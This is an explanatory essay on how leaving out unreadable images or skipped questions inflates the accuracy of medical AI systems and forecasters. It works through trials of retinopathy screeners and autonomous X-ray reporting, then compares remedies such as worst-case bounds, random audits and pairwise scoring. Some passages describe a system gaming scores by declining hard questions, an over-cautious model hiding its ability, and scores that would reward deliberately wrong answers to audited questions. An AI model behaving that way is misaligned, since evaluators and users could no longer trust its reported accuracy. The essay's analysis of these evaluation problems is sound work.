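Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test detects. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Reporting both avoids the problem with Finley's tornado forecasts, because a test that clears everyone has a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity of zero. However, it isn't obvious how either figure should count a patient who gets no result.

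Suppose a system screens 1,000 people, 200 of whom have the disease. It can't read the images of 100 of the 1,000, and if forced to guess on those, it would do no better than a coin toss.

| | Readable | Unreadable | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, detected | 135 | 25 | 160 |
| Disease, missed | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| No disease, cleared | 675 | 25 | 700 |
| No disease, flagged | 75 | 25 | 100 |
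| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 50% | 87.5% |

Dropping the unreadable images raises both figures only because those images are harder than the rest.

A real clinic wouldn't toss a coin to decide what to do with the 100 people without a result. If it refers them all to a specialist, it catches everyone with the disease among them and sensitivity rises to 92.5%, but it also refers 50 healthy people unnecessarily and specificity falls to 84.4%. If it sends them all home, sensitivity is only 67.5%. The system's accuracy in use therefore depends partly on what the clinic does when there is no result.

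### The trial of IDx-DR

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that could make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the images. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of IDx-DR at ten primary care sites on people with diabetes not previously diagnosed with retinopathy. Clinic staff with four hours of training took the photographs for the system. Expert photographers then took better images, and an independent center graded these to provide the reference for comparison.

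The trial enrolled 900 people, and 892 completed it. The main analysis covered 819 of those 892 (92%). It excluded 40 people who had no complete reference grade and 33 whose images the AI could not read. The AI detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. Abràmoff and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, with the specificity corrected for the recruitment of extra high-risk patients.

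They called the design "intent-to-screen", which suggests an analysis of everyone who entered the trial, but the main analysis required valid results from both the AI and the reading center. Ten of the 33 people with unreadable images had the disease. The next table adds all 33 back, using the trial's uncorrected counts.

| What happens to the 33 people | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
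| Left out, as in the trial | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| All referred to a specialist | 88.0% | 86.3% |
| All sent home | 83.2% | 89.9% |

The paper's own worst-case analysis assumed that the AI had been wrong about everyone in the other group, the 40 people without a reference grade. This lowered sensitivity to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%. The trial would still have succeeded, since it only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 77.5%. Counting the ten unread people with disease as misses too would lower sensitivity to about 77%, too close to 75% to rule that value out. Counting them as misses is very pessimistic, because a clinic can refer people whose images are unreadable.

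There is no sign that anyone chose the exclusions to improve the system's results. The FDA advised on the design, an outside company locked the software and kept the developer away from it during the trial, and the paper reports what happened to each group. But nearly half of the people left out had clouded lenses or lenses that couldn't be graded, compared with 10% of those analyzed, so the results are less informative about people with cataracts.

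The share of readable images also depends on how hard staff try to get them. IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, gave a result for 96.1% of trial participants with a reference grade, but operators could make three attempts, widen the pupils with eye drops and make three more. Almost a quarter of participants needed the drops.

### Newer trials and their denominators

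By 2026 developers were reporting even fewer unreadable images. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three trials of AEYE-DS, which the FDA cleared in 2022 and 2024. Most of the team works for the developer. The system could read the images of about 99% of people. Its sensitivity was 92% or 93%, and its specificity ranged from 89% to 94%.

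That last figure doesn't cover everyone missing from the analysis. In the first trial, the published percentages imply that the accuracy figures come from 462 people and that the AI couldn't read the images of four more. But the table of participants lists 517 people, so another 51 were left out for other reasons. If the 55 missing people had the disease at the same rate as the rest, about seven of them had it. If the system had missed all seven, its sensitivity would have been 83% instead of 93%. Nothing suggests it would have done so badly, but the paper's text includes no worst-case analysis like the one for IDx-DR.

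Dvey-Aharon and colleagues also compare their 93% with the 86% to 87% reported for IDx-DR on the same camera, and conclude that their system is more sensitive. But the two trials tested different people, and about 12% of those analyzed in the AEYE-DS trial had the disease, compared with 24% in the IDx-DR trial. The AEYE-DS trial also had only 57 diseased patients, so its 95% interval runs from 83% to 97%, which includes the IDx-DR result.

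Small choices of denominator can hide exclusions elsewhere too. In a Chinese study, *Ocular Factors Affecting AI Diagnosis in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening for Resource-Limited Regions* (2026), 97.0% of the eyes that staff had finished photographing were eligible for analysis. Of all the eyes that met the entry criteria, 91.8% were analyzed. A study in Liberia, *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026), measured accuracy only on images in the best of three quality grades. A 2023 review, *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries*, found that most studies excluded images that human graders considered ungradable.

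### Rejected images in Thai clinics

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports a test of Google's eye-screening AI on 29,943 stored images from Thailand's national screening program. A human grader, the AI or both rejected 4,595 of them, about 15%, as ungradable. On the gradable images, the AI had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96%, while the human graders had 73% and 98%.

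In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use the system at 11 Thai clinics and interviewed them. The nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (*MIT Technology Review*, 2020). *Retinal Physician*, a trade magazine, reports rejection rates of 8% to 39%.

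Patients whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Some nurses were frustrated because they believed the rejected images showed healthy eyes, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing them. Google researcher Beede explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that the team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before deciding whether a referral was needed.

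The AI may have been right to reject so many. When it disagreed with a human grader about whether an image in the 2019 test was readable, expert adjudicators agreed with the AI 71% of the time. Evidence from India, however, suggests that an AI can reject too many. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), Google's system rejected 20.9% of 4,537 images for retinopathy grading, while adjudicators rejected 13.1%. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of systems in use, reports rejection rates from 3% to 24% in several studies, and one study in which the AI rejected 36% and an ophthalmologist 16%.

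A low rejection rate isn't always good either. Another Indian study, *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), tested an AI that graded 682 of 686 eyes. Human graders considered 50 of the eyes ungradable, including 21 with cataracts, but the AI rejected almost none of them. A developer can make a system read more images by lowering its quality threshold, so the rejection rate means little without the accuracy on the images it accepts, just as a language model's error rate means little without its answer rate.

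### Reading only the clearly normal X-rays

Some systems are meant to handle only easy cases. They report a chest X-ray as normal when they are very confident and leave the rest to a radiologist. This selection can save a lot of work without making anyone's record misleading, as long as researchers report how many X-rays the system handles and how many of those it gets wrong.

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial system on X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. The system flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and missed one of the 617 with critical findings. The radiologists' original reports had a sensitivity of 72.3%. The comparison favored the AI because it could pass any doubtful X-ray to a radiologist, and it did so with 309 of the 429 normal ones.

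The AI called 130 X-rays normal, and ten of those (one in 13) were abnormal. It would have handled 8.5% of all the X-rays. The error rate was this high despite a sensitivity of 99.1% because 72% of all the patients had abnormal X-rays.

Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies of such systems, including the Danish one, in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. The table compares the Danish study with two much larger ones, using the counts in the review.

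| | Danish hospitals | Visa centers, United Arab Emirates | Indian healthcare sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1,529 | 1,309,443 | 1,012,851 |
| Share that were abnormal | 72% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Share the AI called normal | 8.5% | 71.5% | 99.8% |
| Share of abnormal X-rays missed | 0.9% | 3.8% | 33% |
| Share of "normal" reports that were wrong | 7.7% | 0.08% | 0.10% |

The Indian system missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, yet 99.9% of its "normal" reports were right. Calling every X-ray normal would have been right 99.7% of the time. The error rate among the cases a system handles can be low just because disease is rare, so researchers need to report sensitivity as well.

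Vasilev and colleagues conclude that these systems are ready for clinical use, but they rated all three of these studies as having a high risk of bias. One of the two studies with the best combined results was their own. Their review also gives the share of X-rays handled in the Danish study as 28%, but that is the share of normal X-rays the system cleared. It is more than three times the share of all X-rays the system cleared.

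The choice of denominator matters again in a larger British trial. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a system in the background at five hospital sites for a year while radiologists reported the X-rays as usual. The system classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays, or 20%, as normal. Experts who reviewed the disagreements found 31 clinically significant misses. Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05%, dividing 31 by all 63,083 X-rays. But radiologists would still read the other 80%, so the relevant rate for a patient whose X-ray goes unread is 31 out of 12,422, or one in 400.

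The evidence from breast screening is more encouraging. In a German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), an AI tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, though radiologists still read them. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read those examinations, the AI group would still have had a cancer detection rate 16.7% higher than the group screened without AI, and 15.0% fewer women called back for more tests. This calculation can't show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the remaining examinations.

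The X-rays left for radiologists would be harder on average. At the visa centers, removing the X-rays that the AI called normal would raise the share of abnormal ones from 1.5% to 5.1%. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, warn that radiologists may become more tired, make more mistakes and lose their sense of what a normal X-ray looks like. Radiologists' measured error rate could also rise because the AI had taken the easy cases, so a hospital shouldn't compare it directly with the rate from before the AI was introduced.

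### What the rules require

Under STARD 2015, a widely used checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, researchers should explain how they handled indeterminate results and missing data, but the checklist doesn't specify a method. Researchers can therefore leave unreadable cases out of their main accuracy figures and still follow the checklist, as long as they disclose this.

US rules also allow developers to leave unread patients out of their main accuracy figures. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* created a new category of device whose labeling must describe the performance testing, the patients and the clinical setting. The agency accepted main accuracy figures for IDx-DR that excluded people without a valid result, and the share of readable patients was reported separately. A buyer can combine the two only by assuming how many of the unread patients had the disease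 and what would happen to them.

Countries differ on whether the law lets AI systems report normal images without a human. Oxipit obtained the first European certification for autonomous reports on normal chest X-rays. Vara received certification for normal breast screens in September 2026, valid in 32 European countries, according to Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*. Nash and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that British law still required a human to sign off every report.

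There is also no standard definition of "normal", and a looser one lets a system handle more cases. Plesner's team included X-rays with only minor findings in a follow-up study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024). The share that AI could report rose to more than 20%, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), with fewer clinically relevant errors than in current practice. Nash and colleagues want manufacturers to disclose the definition they used.

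Once radiologists stop reading the X-rays that the AI calls normal, they stop finding its mistakes. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists check a random sample of them. The sample would have to be large. At the British trial's rate of one significant miss in 400, checking 5% of the year's 12,422 "normal" X-rays would mean reading 621 and finding one or two misses.

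## How the remedies compare and what they cost

Organizers and researchers have used eight main remedies for selective answering. Each blocks only some ways of improving a score, and most put some honest forecasters at a disadvantage.

| Remedy | What it stops | What it leaves open | Whom it penalizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common question set | Skipping hard questions and adding easy ones | A slanted choice by whoever sets the questions | Specialists and people with little time |
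| Filled-in default answers | Removing hard questions from the record | Leaving a blank wherever the default would beat one's own answer | People who would have beaten the default but had no time to answer |
| Relative scores | Gaining from questions that are easy for everyone | Seeking out weak or inattentive competitors | People who answer the same questions as experts |
| Sums instead of averages | Skipping questions to protect a good average | Answering in bulk and copying the crowd | Accurate people who answer few questions |
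| Difficulty adjustment | Gaining from an easier set than other people had | Choosing questions that suit one's own strengths | People whose questions were harder than the estimate |
| Priced abstention | Bluffing, and declining questions one could answer | A penalty that doesn't fit the user's needs | Systems built for users with a different tolerance for error |
| Published answer rates | Hiding how much a system skipped | How good the missing answers would have been | Cautious systems, if readers mistake caution for ignorance |
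| Audits | Hiding weak answers behind refusals | Unusually careless or careful answers to the audited questions | Systems and people who must answer questions they had good reason to skip |

Giving everyone the same questions prevents forecasters from choosing easy ones, but they may still have a reason to misreport their beliefs. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, study contests in which everyone forecasts every event and only one person wins. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and knows her only rival will say 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. By her own estimate, reporting 95% raises her chance of winning to 80%, because she then wins if the event happens.

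Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. They propose holding a lottery for each event, in which forecasters with better relative scores have a better chance, and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of events grows.

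Even if the default for a skipped question is the worst score on that question, filling it in can raise a model's average, because the worst score on an easy question can be better than the model's usual score. *modelimportance* (2026) describes software that measures how much each model improves a combined forecast. In its example, one flu model had skipped a forecast for Massachusetts that most models got nearly right, and another had skipped a forecast for Texas on which most models did badly. Giving each model the worst score on the forecast it had skipped raised the first model's average and lowered the second's.

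The treatment of missing forecasts can also change which models look valuable. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (2024) found that the most accurate model consistently ranked as a valuable contributor when missing forecasts were ignored or given an average score, but not when they were heavily penalized.

### Worst-case bounds

Researchers who don't know how a system would have done on the questions it skipped can still calculate the best and worst possible results. Suppose a system answers 60% of the questions and gets 95% of those right, which is 57% of all the questions. Its overall accuracy would be 57% if it got every skipped question wrong and 97% if it got every one right. For an answer rate $c$ and a selective accuracy $a$,

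$$ca \le \text{overall accuracy} \le ca + (1-c).$$

The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind starting in 1989. They require no assumption about why the system skipped a question, so they hold even if it was gaming the score. But the gap between the upper and lower bounds always equals the share of questions skipped, and a longer test doesn't narrow it.

Even wide bounds can settle some comparisons. This system would certainly beat one that answers every question and gets 50% right, but it might or might not beat one that gets 80% right. The same method works for forecasts, since a Brier score lies between 0 and 1. A forecaster who averages 0.10 on 70% of the questions would average between 0.07 and 0.37 on all of them.

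Adding assumptions narrows the bounds. If the system would do no better on the skipped questions than on those it answered, the upper bound falls from 97% to 95%. If every question has two possible answers and the system would do at least as well as a coin toss on the skipped ones, the lower bound rises from 57% to 77%. A reader who doubts either assumption can use the original bound. Anyone can calculate these bounds from a system's answer rate and selective accuracy, so developers should publish both figures.

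### Random audits

An audit gives a more precise estimate by testing a sample of the skipped questions. Suppose evaluators choose 100 of them at random and make the system answer, and it gets 55 right. The estimate of its overall accuracy is

$$0.57 + 0.40 \times 0.55 = 0.79,$$

with a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96 \times 0.40 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{100}} = 0.039,$$

or about 4 percentage points. The audit has replaced a range of 40 points with one of about 8. Four hundred forced answers would halve the margin again. The evaluators must choose the sample themselves, because a system that could choose which skipped questions to answer would pick the easiest.

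Some systems decline questions partly at random, which can make a separate audit unnecessary. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) describes a system that faces 50 easy questions and 50 harder ones. It answers all the easy ones correctly, but answers only ten of the harder ones, chosen at random, and gets eight right. Its selective accuracy is 58/60, or 97%. Each of the ten answers represents five harder questions, so an evaluator can estimate that the system would have got 50 + 5 × 8 = 90 of the 100 questions right if it had answered them all.

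This works only if the system has some chance of answering every kind of question. If it always declines a certain kind, the answers it would have given could be arbitrarily bad, and no statistical method can estimate how bad without further assumptions. The test questions must also be new to the system.

Choe and colleagues simulated two systems that were 86% and 81% accurate on the cases they chose to answer, but would have been 86% and 74% accurate if they couldn't decline any. Their method combines the weighting above with a prediction of how well each system would do on each case. With flexible prediction models, its 95% intervals contained the true difference in about 95% of 1,000 runs. Intervals based on the predictions alone missed it in at least 64% of runs.

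They propose that regulators require developers to reveal a fixed share of the answers their systems withhold. To illustrate the danger, they cite a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which they say found 16 incidents in which the software returned control to the driver seconds before a crash. A safety record that counted only crashes with the software in control would omit these incidents.

How carefully a forecaster or system answers in an audit of skipped questions depends on what the answers count towards. If they count for nothing, a person has little reason to spend an hour researching a question they had already decided to skip, and the audit will underestimate their ability. Evaluators can include the audited answers in the main score. If they audit one skipped question in four, each audited answer should count four times. The expected score is then the same as if the person had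 answered every skipped question as well as the audited ones, so skipping hard questions no longer helps and careless answers lower the score. The audit might then overestimate ability, because people may work harder on answers that count four times.

Some scores create a worse incentive by rewarding a system for having been right to decline. Choe and colleagues discuss one that gives credit for right answers to the questions a system answers and for wrong hidden answers to those it declines. A second system that gets only 60% of the harder questions right would get 80% of all the questions right, compared with 90% for the system in their example, but this score ranks the second system higher, at 0.72 to 0.66. A system trained or paid according to such a score would benefit from giving wrong answers to declined questions in an audit.

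In a better design, the system answers every question and marks the ones it would normally decline. The evaluators then check a random sample of the marked answers. Because they draw the sample after the system has answered, it can't treat the audited questions differently from the other marked ones. It could still give careless answers to all the marked questions, so those answers need to count in the score.

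Audits can also reveal hidden ability, as Che and colleagues found when they forced their over-cautious model to answer.

### Comparing each pair on shared questions

Pairwise comparison calculates relative scores for people who have answered different but overlapping sets of questions. The best-known example is the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention launched in April 2020. Research teams sent it weekly forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in US states and territories. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) covers 79 weeks of these forecasts.

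Teams forecast different weeks and places, which made their average scores misleading. The Hub's main score measures error in deaths, and lower is better. Errors tend to be larger when deaths are high, so a team that skipped the winter surge could have a better average than an equally good team that forecast it. Covering places with hardly any deaths also improved the average, because predicting zero was usually close to right. Cramer and colleagues therefore left the territories out of their main comparison.

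Another solution is to keep only the forecasts that every team made. *Deep COVID-19 Forecasting for Multiple States with Data Augmentation* (2023) did this after excluding models that had made less than 90% of the forecasts. But the shared set shrinks quickly as more teams join. If ten teams each miss a random 10% of the forecasts, only about 35% remain.

Bracher (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic COVID19 forecasts under partial missingness*, proposed comparing two teams at a time instead. The method has three steps:

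1. For each pair of teams, take the forecasts that both made and divide one team's average score by the other's.
2. For each team, calculate the geometric mean of its ratios. With three teams, this means multiplying the three ratios, including a 1 for the team's comparison with itself, and taking the cube root.
3. Divide each result by that of a baseline model. The Hub's baseline used the latest week's number of deaths as its central forecast.

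In this invented example, A is the baseline and two teams each miss a week.

| | Calm week | Rising week | Surge week | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| B | 12 | 24 | skipped | 18 |
| C | skipped | 16 | 48 | 32 |

B has the best plain average and C the worst. But on the two weeks that A and B share, B averages 18 and A averages 15, a ratio of 1.2. On the two weeks that A and C share, C averages 32 and A averages 40, a ratio of 0.8. B and C share only the rising week, when B's score is 1.5 times C's. The geometric means are 1.01 for A, 1.22 for B and 0.81 for C. Dividing each by A's gives 1 for A, 1.2 for B and 0.8 for C, which reverses the original order. The new order is correct because B was 20% worse than A in each week they shared, and C was 20% better.

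In the Hub's results, a combination of all the teams' forecasts had a relative score of 0.61, which means 39% less error than the baseline. Cramer and colleagues included only models that had covered at least 25 of 51 places in at least 47 of the 79 weeks. Twenty-eight models qualified, and the rankings stayed much the same under other thresholds. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) similarly recommends comparing only forecasters who have made at least half of the forecasts, because two forecasters with shorter records may have no forecasts in common. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* has since applied the method to US flu forecasts.

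The method's main assumption is what Bracher calls "non-informative missingness", meaning that the gaps in a team's record are unrelated to how well it would have done compared with the others. The method can therefore correct for a week that was hard for everyone, but not for one that was especially hard for the team that skipped it. Suppose B skipped the surge because its model couldn't handle rapid growth, and would have scored 180. Its average over the three weeks would then have been 72, or 2.4 times A's, but its relative score is still 1.2.

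The final scores can also disagree with a direct comparison of two teams, because each pair of teams has a different set of shared forecasts. In Bracher's early Hub data, the GT-DeepCOVID model had about 1% more error than the baseline on the forecasts both made, but the overall scores implied that the baseline had 14% more error than GT-DeepCOVID. For most other pairs, the two measures agreed more closely.

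### Questions from outside

None of the eight remedies in the table determines who writes the questions, so a forecaster who must answer every question on a list can still look good if a friendly author wrote the list. An independent author removes the forecaster's influence but could still favor one side by accident. Drawing questions at random from a defined class, as Gigerenzer and colleagues did with German cities, also limits the author's influence.

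Writing good questions takes a lot of work, so some researchers have automated it. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by the company FutureSearch. It began with 2,500 texts, most of them news articles and the rest notes on companies' expected revenue. AI agents with web access used these to draft 14,073 questions, with precise rules for resolving each one. Other agents checked whether the questions were worth asking, unambiguous and possible to resolve automatically. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about one in nine.

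The company generated the questions in the fall of 2025 and had AI agents resolve them in January 2026. A human expert then checked 100 at random. Three had no valid answer because the data was unavailable, and the agents had made four mistakes. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions were usable and that the agents resolved about 95% correctly. Careful manual checking took 13 minutes per question, so checking the full set would have taken about 325 hours.

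Bosse and colleagues report that their 4% rate of unusable questions is better than Metaculus's 8%. But their 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the true rate could be as high as Metaculus's. Outside forecasters were more critical than the automatic checks. Of 149 sampled questions, the forecasters accepted 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and considered 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

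An automated test can still lack independence. The company that ran this system also builds forecasting tools, and its checks determined which questions were kept. Gemini 3 Pro helped decide the answers and also had the best Brier score among the forecasting models, 0.134. If the same model misreads a question when forecasting and deciding the answer, the mistake could improve its score. An evaluator could reduce these risks by having someone else choose the news sources and by using different models to resolve the questions.

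Random selection from the news can also produce many related questions. In this set, 121 were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza and 84 were about hurricanes and other extreme weather. One good guess can count several times, so such a set provides less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated questions.

### Registering the full list in advance

Advance registration prevents people from choosing which forecasts to publish after seeing the outcomes. The online essay *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* says that a meaningful record needs numerical, unambiguous forecasts registered beforehand, and enough of them to rule out luck or cherry-picking.

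For registration to prevent cherry-picking, forecasters must commit to the full list of questions and later account for every item on it, including those they skipped or canceled. If they registered each forecast separately, they could register 100 guesses about coin tosses and later publish only the 50 or so that were right. Every published forecast would have a genuine early date, and the record would look perfect. Committing to a full list still doesn't stop forecasters from filling it with easy questions, so registration works best when someone else chooses the questions.

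The plan should also specify how the forecasts will be scored. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* compared forecasts with case and death counts from two organizations, and the overall results were similar. If they had differed, a researcher without a registered plan could have published only the more flattering comparison.

### Costs for specialists and participation

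Rules that require broad coverage can make a useful specialist look unhelpful. Suppose an expert on African elections averages a Brier score of 0.10 on 20 questions in her field, while the crowd averages 0.16. On 80 other questions, she would average 0.22 and the crowd 0.18. If she must answer all 100, she averages 0.196 and the crowd 0.176. The overall comparison is fair for choosing a general forecaster, but ignoring her advice on African elections would be a mistake. Publishing separate scores for each subject avoids this problem, though each score then rests on fewer questions.

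Cramer and colleagues acknowledge that their entry rules may have excluded valuable models that covered only a few places or weeks. A model built for one state could have been useful to that state's health department but would have failed the requirement to cover 25 places.

Strict rules can also drive people away, which matters when the organizer wants a good combined forecast. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance*, combined different numbers of models from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The combined forecasts generally improved as the number of models grew, especially from two to four. Using only the models that had recently done best was not consistently better than using them all.

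Losing a few participants therefore matters most when there are few to begin with. A project with 20 teams can probably lose some to a stricter rule without much harm, but a project with four may get a worse combined forecast. Becker and colleagues used pairwise comparison to handle gaps in participation, so a reasonable evaluation is possible even with incomplete records.

### Lost warnings and new reasons to copy

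If a system must answer every question without expressing doubt, users can't tell its reliable answers from its near-guesses. The system in the audit example was right on 95% of the questions it answered and about 55% of those it skipped. Forcing it to answer them all would give users answers that were right 79% of the time, with no sign of which were less reliable. Evaluators can avoid this by asking for a confidence level with each answer, or by using forced answers only in tests. Researchers may need a forced reading of an unreadable photograph to estimate accuracy, but a clinic shouldn't act on that reading.

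Coverage requirements also encourage forecasters to fill gaps with copied numbers. Under the Hub's rules, a team with a good model for only ten states could have qualified by entering the latest week's death count for 15 more. Its relative score in those 15 states would have been close to 1, the baseline's score, but the extra forecasts would have added no information. They could also have made the combined forecast worse. From July 2020 the Hub used the median of all the teams' forecasts, so enough copies of last week's number would have pulled the median towards it just as deaths began to rise or fall.

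Organizers can reduce copying by letting teams skip questions and filling the blanks with a known default. They can then exclude the defaults from the combined forecast, which they can't do with copied numbers that look like independent forecasts. But weak teams can gain by not answering, as they could under ForecastBench's original rule for blanks.
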